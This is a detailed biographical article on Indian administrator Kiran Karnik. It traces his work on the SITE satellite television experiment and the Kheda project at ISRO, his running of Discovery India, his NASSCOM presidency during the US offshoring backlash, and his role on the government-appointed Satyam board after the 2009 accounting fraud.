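# Kiran Karnik: a career from ISRO and Discovery India to NASSCOM, Satyam and writing about AI

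## Education, satellite television at ISRO and Discovery India, 1969–2001

Kiran Karnik, born in 1947, is an Indian administrator and author who worked in the country's space programme until 1991, directed a consortium for university television until 1995, and then ran the American broadcaster Discovery's business in India until 2001. He was president of NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, from 2001 to 2008, and in 2009 he chaired the board that the government appointed to rescue Satyam Computer Services after an accounting fraud. The first three of these jobs all involved television, and mostly the problem of getting people to watch educational programmes.

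### From physics to the space programme

Karnik took an honours degree in physics at the Institute of Science in Bombay and then a postgraduate diploma at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. According to *Shri Kiran Karnik* (Institute of Science, Mumbai), he joined the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the government's space agency, in 1969, the year it was founded.

Karnik first joined the Atomic Energy Commission, according to his 2001 account in Dataquest's *Indian Software's New Driver*. Its chairman, the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, also led the young space programme. Karnik planned to try public work for two years and expected to fall back on his education if it failed. He had ruled out the multinationals that hired management graduates, since the last thing he wanted to do with his diploma was sell deodorant. After about eighteen months he moved to space research,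 then one of the Commission's activities, and he stayed until 1991. Dataquest gives his time in government as 23 years, which puts the start in 1968 and the move in 1969 or 1970. The usual date of 1969 for the move is therefore right or very nearly so.

### The satellite experiment of 1975–76

Before August 1975, only Delhi, Bombay, Amritsar and Srinagar had television broadcasts, writes the anthropologist Arbind Sinha in *SITE and Its Lessons Beyond Technology*; Calcutta and Madras had none. Reaching villages with conventional television would have meant building transmitters and relay links across the whole country, and too few villagers could read for print to be an alternative. Sarabhai argued that a satellite could broadcast directly to the least developed rural areas without relays, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke recalled in Frontline's *Satellites and saris*.

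NASA wanted to try direct broadcasting by satellite in a large country near the equator, and the US and Indian governments signed an agreement in September 1969. NASA would lend a satellite, ATS-6, for one year, and India would provide the programmes and ground equipment. In 1975 NASA moved ATS-6 from the western hemisphere to a position over East Africa, in view of India, and the Satellite Instructional Television Experiment (SITE) ran from 1 August 1975 to 31 July 1976.

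An earth station at Ahmedabad or Delhi beamed each programme up to the satellite, which sent it back down through a 30-foot dish that engineers had folded like an umbrella for the launch. The large dish concentrated the signal enough for a village to pick it up with a cheap 10-foot antenna of chicken mesh. A box of electronics then converted the signal for the television set. In NDTV's *From Cow Dung To Cosmos*, an interview for SITE's fiftieth anniversary, Karnik compared it to a set-top box for a whole community. Each picture came with two sound channels so that two language groups could watch the same film. The set stood in a school or another public building, usually in the care of a local custodian.

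Most accounts give a round figure of 2,400 villages in six states: Andhra Pradesh, Bihar, Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, Orissa and Rajasthan. Sinha gives nearly 2,330, and the maintenance list for October 1975 adds up to roughly 2,320. That list appears in *Satellite Instructional Television Experiment (SITE)* (1976), the reports of Howard Galloway, NASA's resident representative in India. NASA also gave a figure of more than 5,000, which includes villages within range of ordinary transmitters relaying the satellite's programmes. ISRO chose the directly served villages for their poverty and isolation. In close to 80% of them, the building meant for the television set had no electricity.

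Broadcasts ran for four hours a day. From 10:00 to 11:30, schoolchildren aged 5 to 12 watched programmes of about 22 minutes in Hindi, Kannada, Oriya or Telugu. The evening transmission, from 18:00 to 20:30, was for adults and covered farming, health, family planning and news. Half an hour of it was common to all six states, and the rest was divided by language. During school holidays, the morning slot was used to train teachers. As Galloway described it in October 1975, one specially prepared teacher in each village led a group of about ten others through lectures, the television programme, demonstrations and exams. The plan was to reach at least 96,000 teachers. ISRO now claims that 50,000 were reached in one year, a figure NDTV repeats, which is about half the number planned.

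Keeping the sets running was hard. The 1975 monsoon cut off many villages, and over a hundred in Rajasthan alone were unreachable that autumn. State governments had promised power during broadcasts, but farmers on the same lines used it to run their irrigation pumps, which left the voltage too low for a television. When power returned after a cut, it often surged and blew the set's fuse. ISRO's field researchers began carrying spare fuses, and one researcher was fetched by bicycle to fix a neighbouring village's set. In October 1975 about 82% of sets were working, with state figures ranging from 67% in Bihar to 91% in Madhya Pradesh.

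Karnik told NDTV that the village sets had less downtime than urban ones, which he credited to highly motivated engineers in their early twenties. Galloway saw the same devotion in the maintenance crews. But nearly one village set in five was out of order that October, and neither man gives an urban figure for comparison. Karnik also remembers sets running on batteries, which is accurate for a minority, about 140 villages on the October list, all in Orissa. ISRO found that these sets did better than those on mains power, probably because they were not exposed to swings in voltage.

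### Karnik's part in SITE

Karnik was 28 when SITE's broadcasts began. Ashoka University's *Kiran Karnik* describes him as "a key member of the management team", which is more accurate than the Dataquest profile's claim that he "managed" SITE. Karnik himself names two people senior to him: Yash Pal, director of ISRO's Space Applications Centre in Ahmedabad, and E. V. Chitnis, the programme manager, whom he calls the mentor of a young and impatient team. Galloway's reports from the time support this. Chitnis chaired a review after most days' broadcasts and a longer one each Monday, and insisted that staff collect and sign for every possible piece of data daily.

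*Planning for Satellite Broadcasting*, by Karnik and Romesh Chander (1976), is a 71-page volume that UNESCO published in its series on mass communication. It describes how the planners chose the villages, organised the studios and designed the research. Some lists call Karnik and Chander its editors, but the University of Illinois library catalogues both as authors. The volume is better evidence of what Karnik did at SITE than the later profiles, because it dates from the experiment itself.

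### What the evaluations found

The agreement with NASA required an "objective and quantitative social evaluation plan", and SITE's evaluation went well beyond that. Researchers questioned villagers before, midway through and after the broadcasts, returning to the same people where they could. A separate study compared villages without SITE, villages with SITE, and villages with SITE plus a helper who connected people with government services. That comparison was well chosen because it could show whether information was useful to people who had no means of acting on it. The study also left some groups out of the first round of questions to check whether the questions themselves had changed people's answers. The national council for educational research tested the schoolchildren. Nine anthropologists began eighteen-month stays in selected villages, and Sinha was one of the two who completed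 them.

At first, 200 to 600 people gathered around each set, but audiences fell to between 60 and 80 as equipment failed and viewers had farm work to do. ISRO's figure of around 200,000 beneficiaries comes to a little over 80 people per village, which is closer to the later audiences than to the early crowds. About 52% of viewers said they were willing to apply what they had learned, but this is a weak measure because people can say so to an interviewer without acting on it.

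UNESCO later asked the sociologist M. S. Gore to condense 19 volumes of SITE research into one and to judge whether the methods were sound. According to the communication researcher Sanjay Bharthur's summary in *From Demonstration to Destiny*, Gore concluded that awareness and short-term knowledge of farming, health, hygiene, nutrition and family planning had risen modestly. The gains were uneven. Caste, gender and the farming season affected who watched and how often, and much depended on whether the sets worked and local services followed up the advice. Gore thought SITE had proved that satellite broadcasting to villages was feasible, but not that it would bring about their development.

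The Indian Planning Commission's *Evaluation Report on Satellite Instructional Television Experiment (SITE)* (1981) describes the Commission's own study, which included surveys before and after the year-long experiment and three rounds of observation during it. According to Bharthur, who did fieldwork for SITE as a young researcher, this evaluation differed sharply from the others, and the Commission questioned both SITE's effect on development and the case for expanding rural television quickly. The Commission's doubts carry some weight because, unlike ISRO, it had not built the system it was judging.

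SITE's results are harder to interpret because the experiment coincided with the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and controlled the press, and with an aggressive family planning drive that frightened many villagers. SITE also covered family planning, so a change in what people told interviewers about it might have come from the broadcasts, the drive, or caution about who was asking. Sinha adds that villagers often came to trust television more than local officials and teachers, which was not clearly a good thing when the government had so much control over the media.

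None of this delayed the argument for INSAT, the national satellite system that India launched in the 1980s. That argument was under way while SITE was still on the air and before the full social results were in. Bharthur attributes this to the momentum of the space and broadcasting agencies, and the sequence is hard to explain otherwise.

### Kheda and the UNESCO prize

SITE's programmes came from studios in Delhi, Cuttack, Hyderabad and Bombay, far from the villages that received them. On 15 August 1975 the whole network carried the Prime Minister's Independence Day speech. Alongside SITE, ISRO ran the Kheda project in Kheda district, Gujarat, using a small transmitter in the village of Pij. Sinha counts 443 villages there, in addition to those in the six states. Kheda also received the national programme from Delhi through a microwave link from Ahmedabad, but it carried more local material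 than SITE. The Ahmedabad studio made about nine and a half hours of Gujarati programmes in August 1975 and twelve and a half in September.

In September 1975 the studio's engineers found a way to broadcast directly from a portable video recorder that cost about $2,000, so a crew could record in a village faster and more cheaply than on film. Researchers analysed viewers' reactions and took the results back to the producers. Karnik told NDTV that the project worked with cooperatives and that villagers began making programmes themselves. In *Mass Communication and Participation*, a 1986 master's thesis at Michigan State University, Padmaja Chiruvolu treated Kheda as a test of whether broadcasting could come close to conversation between people and so draw viewers into taking part.

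The evidence for Kheda's effects is weaker than for SITE's. The Better India, a popular news site, reports that 96% of villagers who watched a broadcast on immunisation knew its benefits afterwards, compared with 24% of those who did not watch. But people who turned up to watch may well have been better informed to begin with. ISRO kept Kheda going after the planned year ended in 1976. In 1985, when the state broadcaster Doordarshan opened a full station in Ahmedabad, the authorities decided to move the Pij transmitter to Madras.

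The Kheda project won UNESCO's first prize for rural communication, given by its International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), although some biographies of Karnik credit SITE. Ashoka University's profile credits Kheda, as did Karnik himself in an NDTV interview otherwise devoted to praising SITE. The dates also support Kheda, since UNESCO founded the IPDC in 1980, four years after SITE ended, and The Better India dates the award to 1984. The biographies that credit SITE use almost the same sentence that Ashoka University's profile uses for Kheda, so the error most likely came from careless copying.

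Karnik claims Kheda as partly his own work, and the Ashoka University profile supports him, describing him as deeply involved in conceiving and overseeing the project. He also credits Kheda with inspiring the low-power transmitters that Doordarshan later put up across India, at one point one a day. The hardware was a success, but Bharthur describes the INSAT years as a period of central management in which coverage was the measure of success, while shared viewing and local relevance faded.

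### From ISRO to university television

From 1983 to 1991 Karnik directed ISRO's Development and Educational Communication Unit, which worked on using satellites for teaching and rural development. Just before that, he was special assistant to the secretary-general of UNISPACE 82, the United Nations' 1982 conference on outer space. He also had a long consulting assignment for UNESCO in Afghanistan. In 1998, after he had left the space programme, the International Astronautical Federation gave him its Frank J. Malina medal for space education.

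Karnik was the first director of the Consortium for Educational Communication, from 1991 to 1995. The University Grants Commission, which funds India's universities, had set it up to coordinate their media centres and to supply *Countrywide Classroom*, a series of television programmes for college students. At least one online biography mistakenly says he held the post until 2005. *Kiran Karnik*, a curriculum vitae published by the Reserve Bank of India, gives 1991–95, and by 2005 he had left Discovery and was running NASSCOM.

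The job frustrated him. He told Dataquest that officials talked about meaningful television while song and dance took over the screen, and that his plans kept getting stuck in the bureaucracy. He had argued for more than two decades that television could inform people who couldn't read, and he now thought the government was less serious about this than he was. At Discovery he would have no such layers of officials above him, and he could try to prove that informative television could be enjoyable and cover its costs.

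### Selling Discovery in India

Discovery Channel opened in South Asia in August 1995. Sources agree that Karnik ran its Indian business, but they variously give his title as managing director, chief executive and chief operating officer. The channel showed documentaries, most of them foreign, to cable viewers who could switch to films, cricket or cartoons. In an interview with Y. Siva Sankar, *We are extremely successful despite the market's weakness for song and dance* (1998), Karnik explained how he planned to market the channel.

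Discovery began by dubbing its programmes into Hindi because, as Karnik put it, the channel was "a whole load of pretty pictures" to viewers who did not know English. Good dubbing was expensive, and audiences in Tamil Nadu, Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal did not want Hindi. Discovery later arranged for Vijaya, a Tamil channel, to carry programmes in Tamil.

Karnik said Discovery would not "Indianise" its output, as MTV and its rival Channel [V] had done with apparent success. It would show more Indian subjects, but only where they made material good enough for its channels worldwide, and Indian producers would not necessarily make the programmes, whereas local production had been the aim in Kheda. Karnik did not present this as a retreat, and perhaps it wasn't one, since a company with programmes for 149 countries had little reason to film in one district for that district alone.

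Karnik reckoned that a channel like Discovery cost 500 million rupees (50 crore) a year and would probably lose money for its first four years, so nobody with less than 2 billion rupees should try. Discovery's advertising revenue in 1997 was up 250% on the year before, though he would not disclose the base, and the advertising market as a whole was shrinking. Foreign ownership also faced a 49% cap under a draft broadcasting law. Karnik did not want an Indian majority partner who might run the channel purely for profit, and he hoped the government would exempt Discovery because it was in some sense educational.

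His remedy was to make Discovery a pay channel in April 1999, despite cable operators' fears that higher bills would drive customers away. Karnik had expected to lose at most a tenth of subscribers if channels went pay. Instead, Discovery's reach grew from 10 million homes in August 1998 to 18 million in December 2000, when Alokananda Chakraborty and Francis reported his coming departure in *Kiran Karnik to quit Discovery*. These figures are largely the company's own, and they count homes that could receive the channel, not people watching it.

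Discovery also sought to reach schools. It started a quiz in 1996 with the National Science Centre, in which 64 schools took part, and created a "Discover Hour" for different classes. Its sister channel, Animal Planet, followed in 1999 and had reached 6.5 million homes by February 2001, according to the trade report *Discovery lines up new programmes; Karnik's replacement still not decided*. By then Discovery also had a partnership with Doordarshan, in Hindi and English.

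Discovery met one half of Karnik's test by building an audience for factual television that competitors noticed, but it had not made a profit by the time he left. In 2025 he told NDTV that National Geographic arrived as a rival after five years, which showed that Discovery had created a market. National Geographic actually arrived sooner, which if anything helps his argument. Siva Sankar was already asking about it in August 1998, three years after Discovery's launch, and by the end of 2000 it was in 10 to 12 million homes. Chakraborty and Francis reported that Discovery was still losing money in December 2000. The following year, when Discovery's reach was put at 23 million homes, Karnik told Dataquest that the channel had "almost" broken even when he left.

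Karnik announced his departure from Discovery India on 13 December 2000, saying he had always meant to stay three to five years. Deepak Shourie was to take over on 7 May 2001, according to exchange4media's *Deepak Shourie to head Discovery India on May 7* (2001). Karnik gave up the vice-presidency of the Indian Broadcasting Foundation, the broadcasters' trade body, the same day, according to exchange4media's *Kiran Karnik quits IBF board* (2001). When the news of his departure broke, he had told Chakraborty and Francis that he had no job and no offers, but NASSCOM made him an offer within the year.

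## President of NASSCOM, 2001–2008

NASSCOM, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, represents India's software exporters and business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, which run call centres, payrolls and other office work for clients abroad. It was founded in 1988 and had more than 1,100 members, Indian and foreign, by mid-2007. Many of them competed for the same customers and staff, so the association kept to matters on which they could agree, such as tax, visas, the supply of graduates and India's reputation. According to a 2005 biography of Karnik from the Delhi research institute TERI, the president's main job was to build "global brand equity" for the industry.

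### Replacing Dewang Mehta

Karnik's predecessor, Dewang Mehta, died in office, in a hotel in Australia. The recruitment firm Korn Ferry ran the search for a successor, and Dataquest reported in 2001 that most people exclaimed when they heard Karnik's name. Business India (2004) compared Mehta to Elvis Presley and Karnik to Bob Dylan.

Vijay Mukhi, a member of NASSCOM's executive council, said the organisation already had plenty of software experts but lacked someone who could sell Indian software to the world. He thought Karnik's success at Discovery showed that Karnik could do this. Harish Mehta, who chaired the selection committee, also valued Karnik's skill at reaching consensus and his experience of building organisations and education systems.

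Karnik told Dataquest in his last interview as president that he had had almost no connection with the industry. As a student in Ahmedabad, he had briefly met Narayana Murthy of the software company Infosys, but he had no other link. He was not much interested at first. When he suggested ideas to the committee, such as tying the industry's growth to India's development and to its home market, the members asked why he didn't come and do it himself.

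Karnik took office on 15 September 2001. He wanted NASSCOM to become an institution like India's general business federations, with figures people could trust and estimates clearly marked. He also worried about China, which had a large home market and was learning English. He hoped India had three years before China caught up, but was not sure it had even that long.

### Exports, jobs and credit

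Karnik told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, that India exported $6.2 billion of software and BPO services in 2000–01, $7.7 billion in 2001–02 and $9.5 billion in 2002–03. NASSCOM's figure for 2007–08, the year he left, was $40.4 billion, which the government repeated to parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Growth in IT Sector* (2010). Exports therefore grew by about 32% a year from 2001–02. The Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software & Information Technology Services Exports* gives a lower total for 2007–08, $34.8 billion, but that is still more than four times the 2001–02 figure.

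Employment is harder to compare. NASSCOM counted 522,250 IT professionals in 2001–02 and 650,000 in 2002–03, but CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reported that over 260,000 of the 650,000 worked for organisations that only used software. The other 390,000 worked for software and BPO companies. NASSCOM's figure for 2008 was 2.01 million, according to a parliamentary answer in Core Sector Communique's *Employment opportunities in I.T. Sector* (2009). Employment grew fivefold in five years if the 2008 figure also excludes staff at organisations that only used software, and about threefold if it includes them.

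Karnik can claim only a small part of the credit for this growth. Exports had grown faster before his term, by roughly 45% a year between 1989–90 and 2000–01, though from a tiny base. He said that Mehta had built the initial momentum. Clients abroad were buying skilled, English-speaking labour at low prices, an advantage that no trade association had created. When his last interviewers at Dataquest suggested that NASSCOM's members got on well because growth was coming anyway, Karnik replied that the industry had grown because they did not fight over small issues. His example was the decision to let foreign companies join, which he credited to the industry's leaders at the time.

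A trade association's president could matter more when foreign governments threatened the industry's business. Karnik said the two achievements that pleased him most were surviving the troubles of 2002–03 and seeing the industry spread to smaller cities.

### The American backlash

The dispute began when a contractor moved a New Jersey welfare call centre abroad. The state was paying the contractor $326,000 a month to handle calls with people on benefits. In March 2002 State Senator Shirley Turner introduced a bill to reserve work on state contracts for people authorised to work in the United States. In eWeek's *Outsourcing Debate* (2003), Turner said the contractor had paid workers $8 to $10 an hour in America and $1 to $2 overseas, but had given the state no rebate. New Jersey was telling welfare recipients to find jobs while paying to have jobs they could do moved elsewhere. When asked,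 Turner agreed that the bill was protectionist.

The state Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2002. Karnik told the news agency IANS that the bill was "really very inconsequential" because he knew of no Indian company doing such work there, but that he would be concerned if other states followed (The Tribune, 2002). In February 2003 he still called the backlash a blip that would pass once Western economies recovered (Rediff, *BPO backlash just a blip, says Nasscom chief*, 2003).

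Other states followed. Connecticut considered a bill aimed at companies incorporated abroad, Maryland considered a task force to study outsourcing, and Washington state considered giving preference to firms that did at least 60% of the work locally. NASSCOM sent a delegation to the United States in March 2003 and hired a public relations firm to lobby on its behalf, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Outsourcing of Business Services*, an Indian government statement.

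In New Jersey, NASSCOM and other technology lobbyists proposed an amendment that would allow offshore work if it cost less or promised better quality. Since companies mostly send work offshore because it costs less, this exception would have removed most of the bill's effect. On 6 March the committee chairman postponed the bill's hearing so that Turner could listen to its opponents. eWeek noted that Indian news reports credited the postponement to NASSCOM and the Information Technology Association of America, a trade body.

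Indiana cancelled a contract with the American arm of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's largest software firms. The legal news service Out-Law reported that Governor Joe Kernan blamed procedures rather than the company, saying the procedures had "virtually knocked Indiana companies out of the running". Karnik was still unworried on 6 January 2004, saying in Rediff's *No worry over BPO backlash* (2004) that Indiana would offer the contract again and TCS could bid.

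Less than three weeks later, Karnik was "dismayed" that the US Senate had passed a $328 billion spending bill that barred contractors from sending some federal work abroad. In Rediff's *US BPO ban dismaying* (2004), he said he understood that the ban covered two departments and would lapse in September, and that federal contracts made up less than 2% of India's software exports. Observers whom Frontline consulted put the possible loss higher, at 2% to 5%.

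On 4 March the Senate voted 70 to 26 for a much wider measure from Senator Christopher Dodd. It would stop most civilian agencies from using contractors outside the country, according to Government Executive's *Senate approves restrictions on offshore outsourcing* (2004). The National Foreign Trade Council, a business lobby, complained in *NFTC Disappointed at Senate Passage of Outsourcing Amendment* (2004) that it would also restrict federal money for states unless they certified that none of the contract work it paid for would go offshore. By July more than 100 bills were pending in 38 states, five states had passed restrictions and two had vetoed them, Rai (2004) reported in *India Sees Backlash Fading Over Boom in Outsourcing*. The Senate vote alone did not make Dodd's measure law, and the only federal restriction Rai listed was the one from January.

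NASSCOM lobbied hard even though so little revenue was at stake. Karnik explained that most of India's business came from private companies, and that hostile statements by politicians "make customers wary", as he put it in an article reproduced by Shorenstein APARC, a Stanford research centre. Rai's reporting supports him. Early in 2004, American executives visited India in secret and forbade Indian suppliers to publicise their contracts.

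### Karnik's case for offshoring

Karnik's statements of 2003 and 2004, together with a study that NASSCOM commissioned, make up an argument with five premises:

1. Trade in services benefits both countries. The United States had long promoted free trade, and India was doing its part by cutting tariffs and giving American companies two large contracts to computerise its income tax system.
2. Offshore work costs less and improves quality, and governments with budget deficits need those savings as much as companies do.
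3. America's population is ageing and the country will run short of workers, so it must either import labour or export work.
4. The number of Americans who lose their jobs to offshoring will be small beside that shortage, and they can retrain.
5. In America economics has always prevailed over politics, so restrictions will not last.

The labour shortage was central to Karnik's speech of September 2004, which appears in Business Standard's *US cannot stop outsourcing, says Karnik* (2004). The numbers came from an October 2003 study for NASSCOM by the research firm Evalueserve. According to domain-b (2003), the study forecast that America would lack 5.6 million workers by 2010 and that protectionism could cost the economy up to $2 trillion. Domain-b added drily that hiring a consultant to write a helpful report was a well-known American strategy. Evalueserve's chief executive told Rediff that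 about 1.3 million jobs would move offshore between 2003 and 2010, affecting one million American workers. The shortage did not occur, and by 2010, after the financial crisis, more than 9% of American workers were unemployed.

The study also calculated that every $100 of call-centre work sent abroad brought $143 back to the American economy. According to Tech Monitor, this money came from repatriated profits, telecoms sales and cost savings. If that list is complete, the figure looks far too high, because the McKinsey Global Institute, which also favoured offshoring, found only $67 for every $100 from savings, exports and repatriated profits.

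McKinsey reached its own, more famous total of $1.14 by adding 47 cents that laid-off Americans would earn in new jobs. Unless those workers find other jobs at reasonable pay, the United States gets back less than the dollar it sent abroad.

The economist Josh Bivens attacked McKinsey's calculation in *Truth and consequences of offshoring*, a briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute in Washington. McKinsey had studied companies that had already chosen to offshore, which were most likely to profit from it. Bivens argued that American workers lost even by McKinsey's numbers. Companies saved 58 cents on each dollar while workers ended up with 47 cents in wages, and Bivens counted the 11-cent difference as income moved from workers to shareholders or customers. Subtracting wages from savings is debatable, but the 47 cents are the only part of McKinsey's total that certainly goes to the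 people who lost their jobs.

Bivens also cited a point by the economist Paul Samuelson that applies to software in particular. If offshoring makes foreign producers much better at something America exports, the price of those exports can fall and leave America poorer as a whole. Karnik's claim that trade benefits every country would be false in this case, though Bivens showed only that it was possible.

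American workers gave their side of the offshoring debate at a hearing on 5 March 2004, recorded in the Senate Democratic Policy Committee's *Shipping American Jobs Overseas* (2004). Terrance Antisdel had worked for the telecoms company Lucent for 35 years when it laid off his whole bargaining unit and moved the work to Poland. Senator Dianne Feinstein described engineers at Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, who had gone to India to train staff in software testing. Palm then laid off 14 engineers, and only one had since found work.

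Opposition senators chose these cases in an election year, and they can't show how the average displaced worker fared. Antisdel also blamed the telecoms slump for some of Lucent's cuts. But the cases expose a gap in Karnik's argument. A labour shortage expected in 2010 did not help an engineer laid off in 2003, and a policy that benefits the country does not compensate the people it harms unless someone arranges compensation. In its study, NASSCOM accepted that offshoring would hurt some workers in the short term and offered retraining as the remedy.

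Karnik answered the charge that Indian call centres were "data sweat shops" with figures on pay. Citing a survey by NASSCOM and the consultancy Hewitt, he told Knowledge at Wharton that the average call-centre worker earned $180 a month. That was five times India's income per head and about two and a half times what other jobs paid a new graduate. These were good jobs by Indian standards, but the pay was too low in dollars for American workers to compete.

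His prediction that economics would win held up over the following months. In July 2004 Infosys reported that its quarterly profit had risen 39%, and Rai wrote that the protests had never seemed to hurt business. One analyst thought they had been free publicity. NASSCOM's lobbying may have helped to stall the New Jersey bill, but American business groups also opposed it, and an improving economy probably did more than either to calm the dispute.

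### Data security and policy at home

Turner had also objected in 2003 that overseas call-centre staff could see welfare clients' life histories and financial details, a concern that low cost did not address. NASSCOM's August 2007 fact sheet, *Indian ITES-BPO Industry*, advertised a "world class information security environment" based on precautions by individual firms, backed by Indian law. But amendments to strengthen that law, the Information Technology Act of 2000, were still only proposals. NASSCOM created the Data Security Council of India, which promotes data protection, under Karnik's successor.

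In India, Karnik pressed the government to lower tariffs on computer hardware and worked with it to set up new institutes of information technology. NASSCOM also helped to create finishing schools for graduates and paid for projects to popularise mathematics. The domestic market he had wanted to build grew by 43% in 2007–08, faster than exports, according to domain-b's *Indian IT sector revenues aggregate $64 billion* (2008). That figure includes hardware, and exports were still much larger.

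As he left, Karnik criticised the government most sharply over its treatment of small companies. It was replacing a scheme of software technology parks, which had encouraged entrepreneurs, with special economic zones. He said this helped "builders and large companies", because someone with a new business could hardly buy thirty acres for a zone. The complaint was unusual for the head of an association in which large companies were so prominent. He also accused the government of taking an accountant's view of the industry in the previous year's budget, as though the industry had finished growing and was ready to be taxed.

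Criticism of Karnik's leadership was mild and mostly about whether he could replace Mehta. *IT's key influencers making a difference*, in Dataquest, said he had adapted easily to the role of ambassador during a hard year but that it was too early for a final verdict. In Business India, Karnik replied to the doubters that he was standing on a very tall man's shoulders. In November 2003 a Business Standard editorial praised McKinsey's defence of offshoring and complained that Indian bodies like NASSCOM should have produced such evidence. NASSCOM had released its own study the month before, so the study seems to have made little impression even in India.

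### Awards and departure

Forbes named Karnik its "Face of the Year" in December 2003. According to Rediff's *Kiran Karnik is Forbes 'Face of the Year'* (2003), readers had voted offshoring the most significant trend of the year, and the magazine chose Karnik because he was in a position to direct it. Business Standard's *The challenge ahead* reported that he appeared on the magazine's cover, but Business India attributed the feature to the website, Forbes.com, which is more likely. Dataquest made him its Person of the Year in 2005, and in 2007 the Indian government gave him the Padma Shri, its fourth-highest civilian award.

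Sources give either 2007 or 2008 as the end of Karnik's presidency because the handover took most of a year. News that he would leave came out in April 2007, a month after his sixtieth birthday. In October NASSCOM chose Som Mittal, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, to succeed him. Karnik stepped down on 31 January 2008, so the term of 2001 to 2008 given in the Reserve Bank's curriculum vitae, *Kiran Karnik*, is correct.

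Karnik left because NASSCOM's staff rules, drawn up after he arrived, set a retirement age of 60. Some industry leaders told him that hardly anyone retired at 60 any more, and he answered that they could change the rule once he had gone. He said he wanted to do more reading and writing, which had also been his plan when he left Discovery.

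## The government-nominated board of Satyam, 2009

Karnik's retirement lasted less than a year. On 7 January 2009 B. Ramalinga Raju, the founder and chairman of Satyam Computer Services in Hyderabad, confessed to falsifying the company's accounts. Four days later the government asked Karnik to join the board that would try to save it. Satyam was India's fourth-largest IT company, with about 53,000 employees. It worked in more than 60 countries, writing and maintaining software, advising clients on their computer systems and doing their back-office work.

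### What Raju confessed

Raju (2009), in *Satyam chairman Ramalinga Raju's letter*, told the old board that 50.4 billion rupees (5,040 crore, or $1.04 billion) of the 53.61 billion in cash on the company's books, about 94%, did not exist. He also corrected Satyam's operating profit for the quarter to September 2008 from 24% of revenue to 3%.

Satyam's shares also traded in New York, so the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated too. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2011), senior managers had employees enter 6,603 false invoices through a special login. The system counted these as revenue but hid them from the heads of Satyam's business units, who would have known that nobody had done the work. Managers then forged bank statements to show that customers had paid. The invoices added $1.12 billion in false revenue between April 2003 and September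 2008, about 15% of the revenue Satyam reported. Because the invoiced work was never done, it had no costs, and nearly all of this revenue was counted as profit.

Raju claimed he could not stop. He and his fellow founders owned few shares, and he feared poor results would invite a takeover and expose the gap. In December 2008 he tried to have Satyam buy two property and construction companies, both called Maytas, that his family controlled. The purchase would have replaced the fictitious cash on Satyam's books with real assets, and Satyam would have delayed paying for them. Investors objected so strongly that Satyam dropped the plan the same day, and four independent directors resigned soon afterwards.

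### Why the government replaced the board

On the day of the confession, the finance professor Jayanth Varma (2009) argued for a new board in *Satyam requires government intervention*. He pointed to sections of the Companies Act that allowed the government to ask the Company Law Board, a tribunal for company disputes, to regulate Satyam's affairs. The government made that request within two days.

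On 9 January, in the Company Law Board's *Union Of India (uoi) v. Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2009), the tribunal's chairman, S. Balasubramanian, suspended the remaining directors and told the government to appoint up to ten "persons of eminence", one of whom it could name as chairman. The new board had to meet within seven days and report regularly to the government. Balasubramanian relied on the tribunal's power to regulate a company while a case about its mismanagement is pending. He noted that the four directors still in office had all approved the Maytas purchase.

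Balasubramanian did this without hearing the directors, who had until 20 February to reply. Two former independent directors hired lawyers for the proceedings (Irani, 2009, *Mumbai co will represent Satyam's former directors*). There was a strong case for acting quickly, because clients could leave at any time and the company had almost no cash. But the step was drastic, and *Surviving 'India's Enron'* (Pal Chaudhauri, 2009) described it as the first of its kind.

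Prem Chand Gupta, the corporate affairs minister, told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2009), why the government would not let Satyam fail. He cited the company's 53,000 employees, its 300,000 shareholders and the country's reputation, and said the fraud could have endangered the whole IT industry. The government also had its own reputation to protect. In the same debate, Ram Jethmalani, a member and prominent lawyer, quoted a former senior official who claimed to have sent roughly eight warnings about Satyam to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), and received no response.

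Television channels reported in mid-January that the government was considering a bailout of 16 to 20 billion rupees, but it did not provide one. Gupta told the lower house that the directors were seeking loans on the company's own commercial strength (Lok Sabha, *Financial Assistance to Investors in SCSL*, 2009).

### Director, then chairman

Anurag Goel, the ministry's top official, rang Karnik at home in Delhi at 11 a.m. on Sunday 11 January and asked him to fly to Hyderabad that day, according to *Inside story of Satyam* (Anjum, 2014). The ministry probably chose him because of his years at NASSCOM. It also recruited Deepak Parekh, chairman of the mortgage lender HDFC, and C. Achuthan, a lawyer who had headed the Securities Appellate Tribunal. All three worried that shareholders suing Satyam in America would sue them too, and agreed to serve only after the government promised to seek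 legal protection for them, which the Company Law Board later granted.

Biographies of Karnik disagree about his post because it changed within a month:

- On 11 January he became one of three directors. Rediff's *Parekh, Karnik, Achuthan named on Satyam board* (2009) shows that they had no chairman yet.
- On 15 January the government added Tarun Das of the Confederation of Indian Industry, the accountant T. N. Manoharan and S. B. Mainak of the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation. Karnik was now one of six. Some newspapers called Mainak "S. Balakrishnan", but Gupta gave the full name, Suryakant Balkrishna Mainak, in his statement.
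- On 6 February Gupta announced that Karnik would be chairman of the six, according to Rediff's *Kiran Karnik appointed Satyam chairman* (2009).

Ashoka University's *Kiran Karnik* merges the first and last of these, wrongly implying that he chaired a board of three. The dates also limit the credit he can claim as chairman. By 6 February the board had already hired accountants, arranged loans and chosen a chief executive, and Achuthan had chaired its meeting on 5 February. Karnik shared in those decisions as one director among several, and his chairmanship covered the auction and the handover.

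### Conflicts of interest

The first objections came the day after Karnik's appointment. According to Rediff's *Satyam's new board* (2009), he was a director of the Emergency Management and Research Institute, which Raju had set up, and of EXL, an outsourcing firm that competed directly with Satyam's BPO business. Parekh was a director of WNS, another competitor.

"There is no conflict of interest," Gupta replied, though he had been asked about Parekh. WNS said the government and the tribunal should decide. Financial Edge's *Mr.Karnik* (2009), a blog copy of a press report, mentions a later clarification that EXL and Satyam did not compete. The clarification contradicts the first report, and neither report explains the difference or gives a specific answer about Raju's institute.

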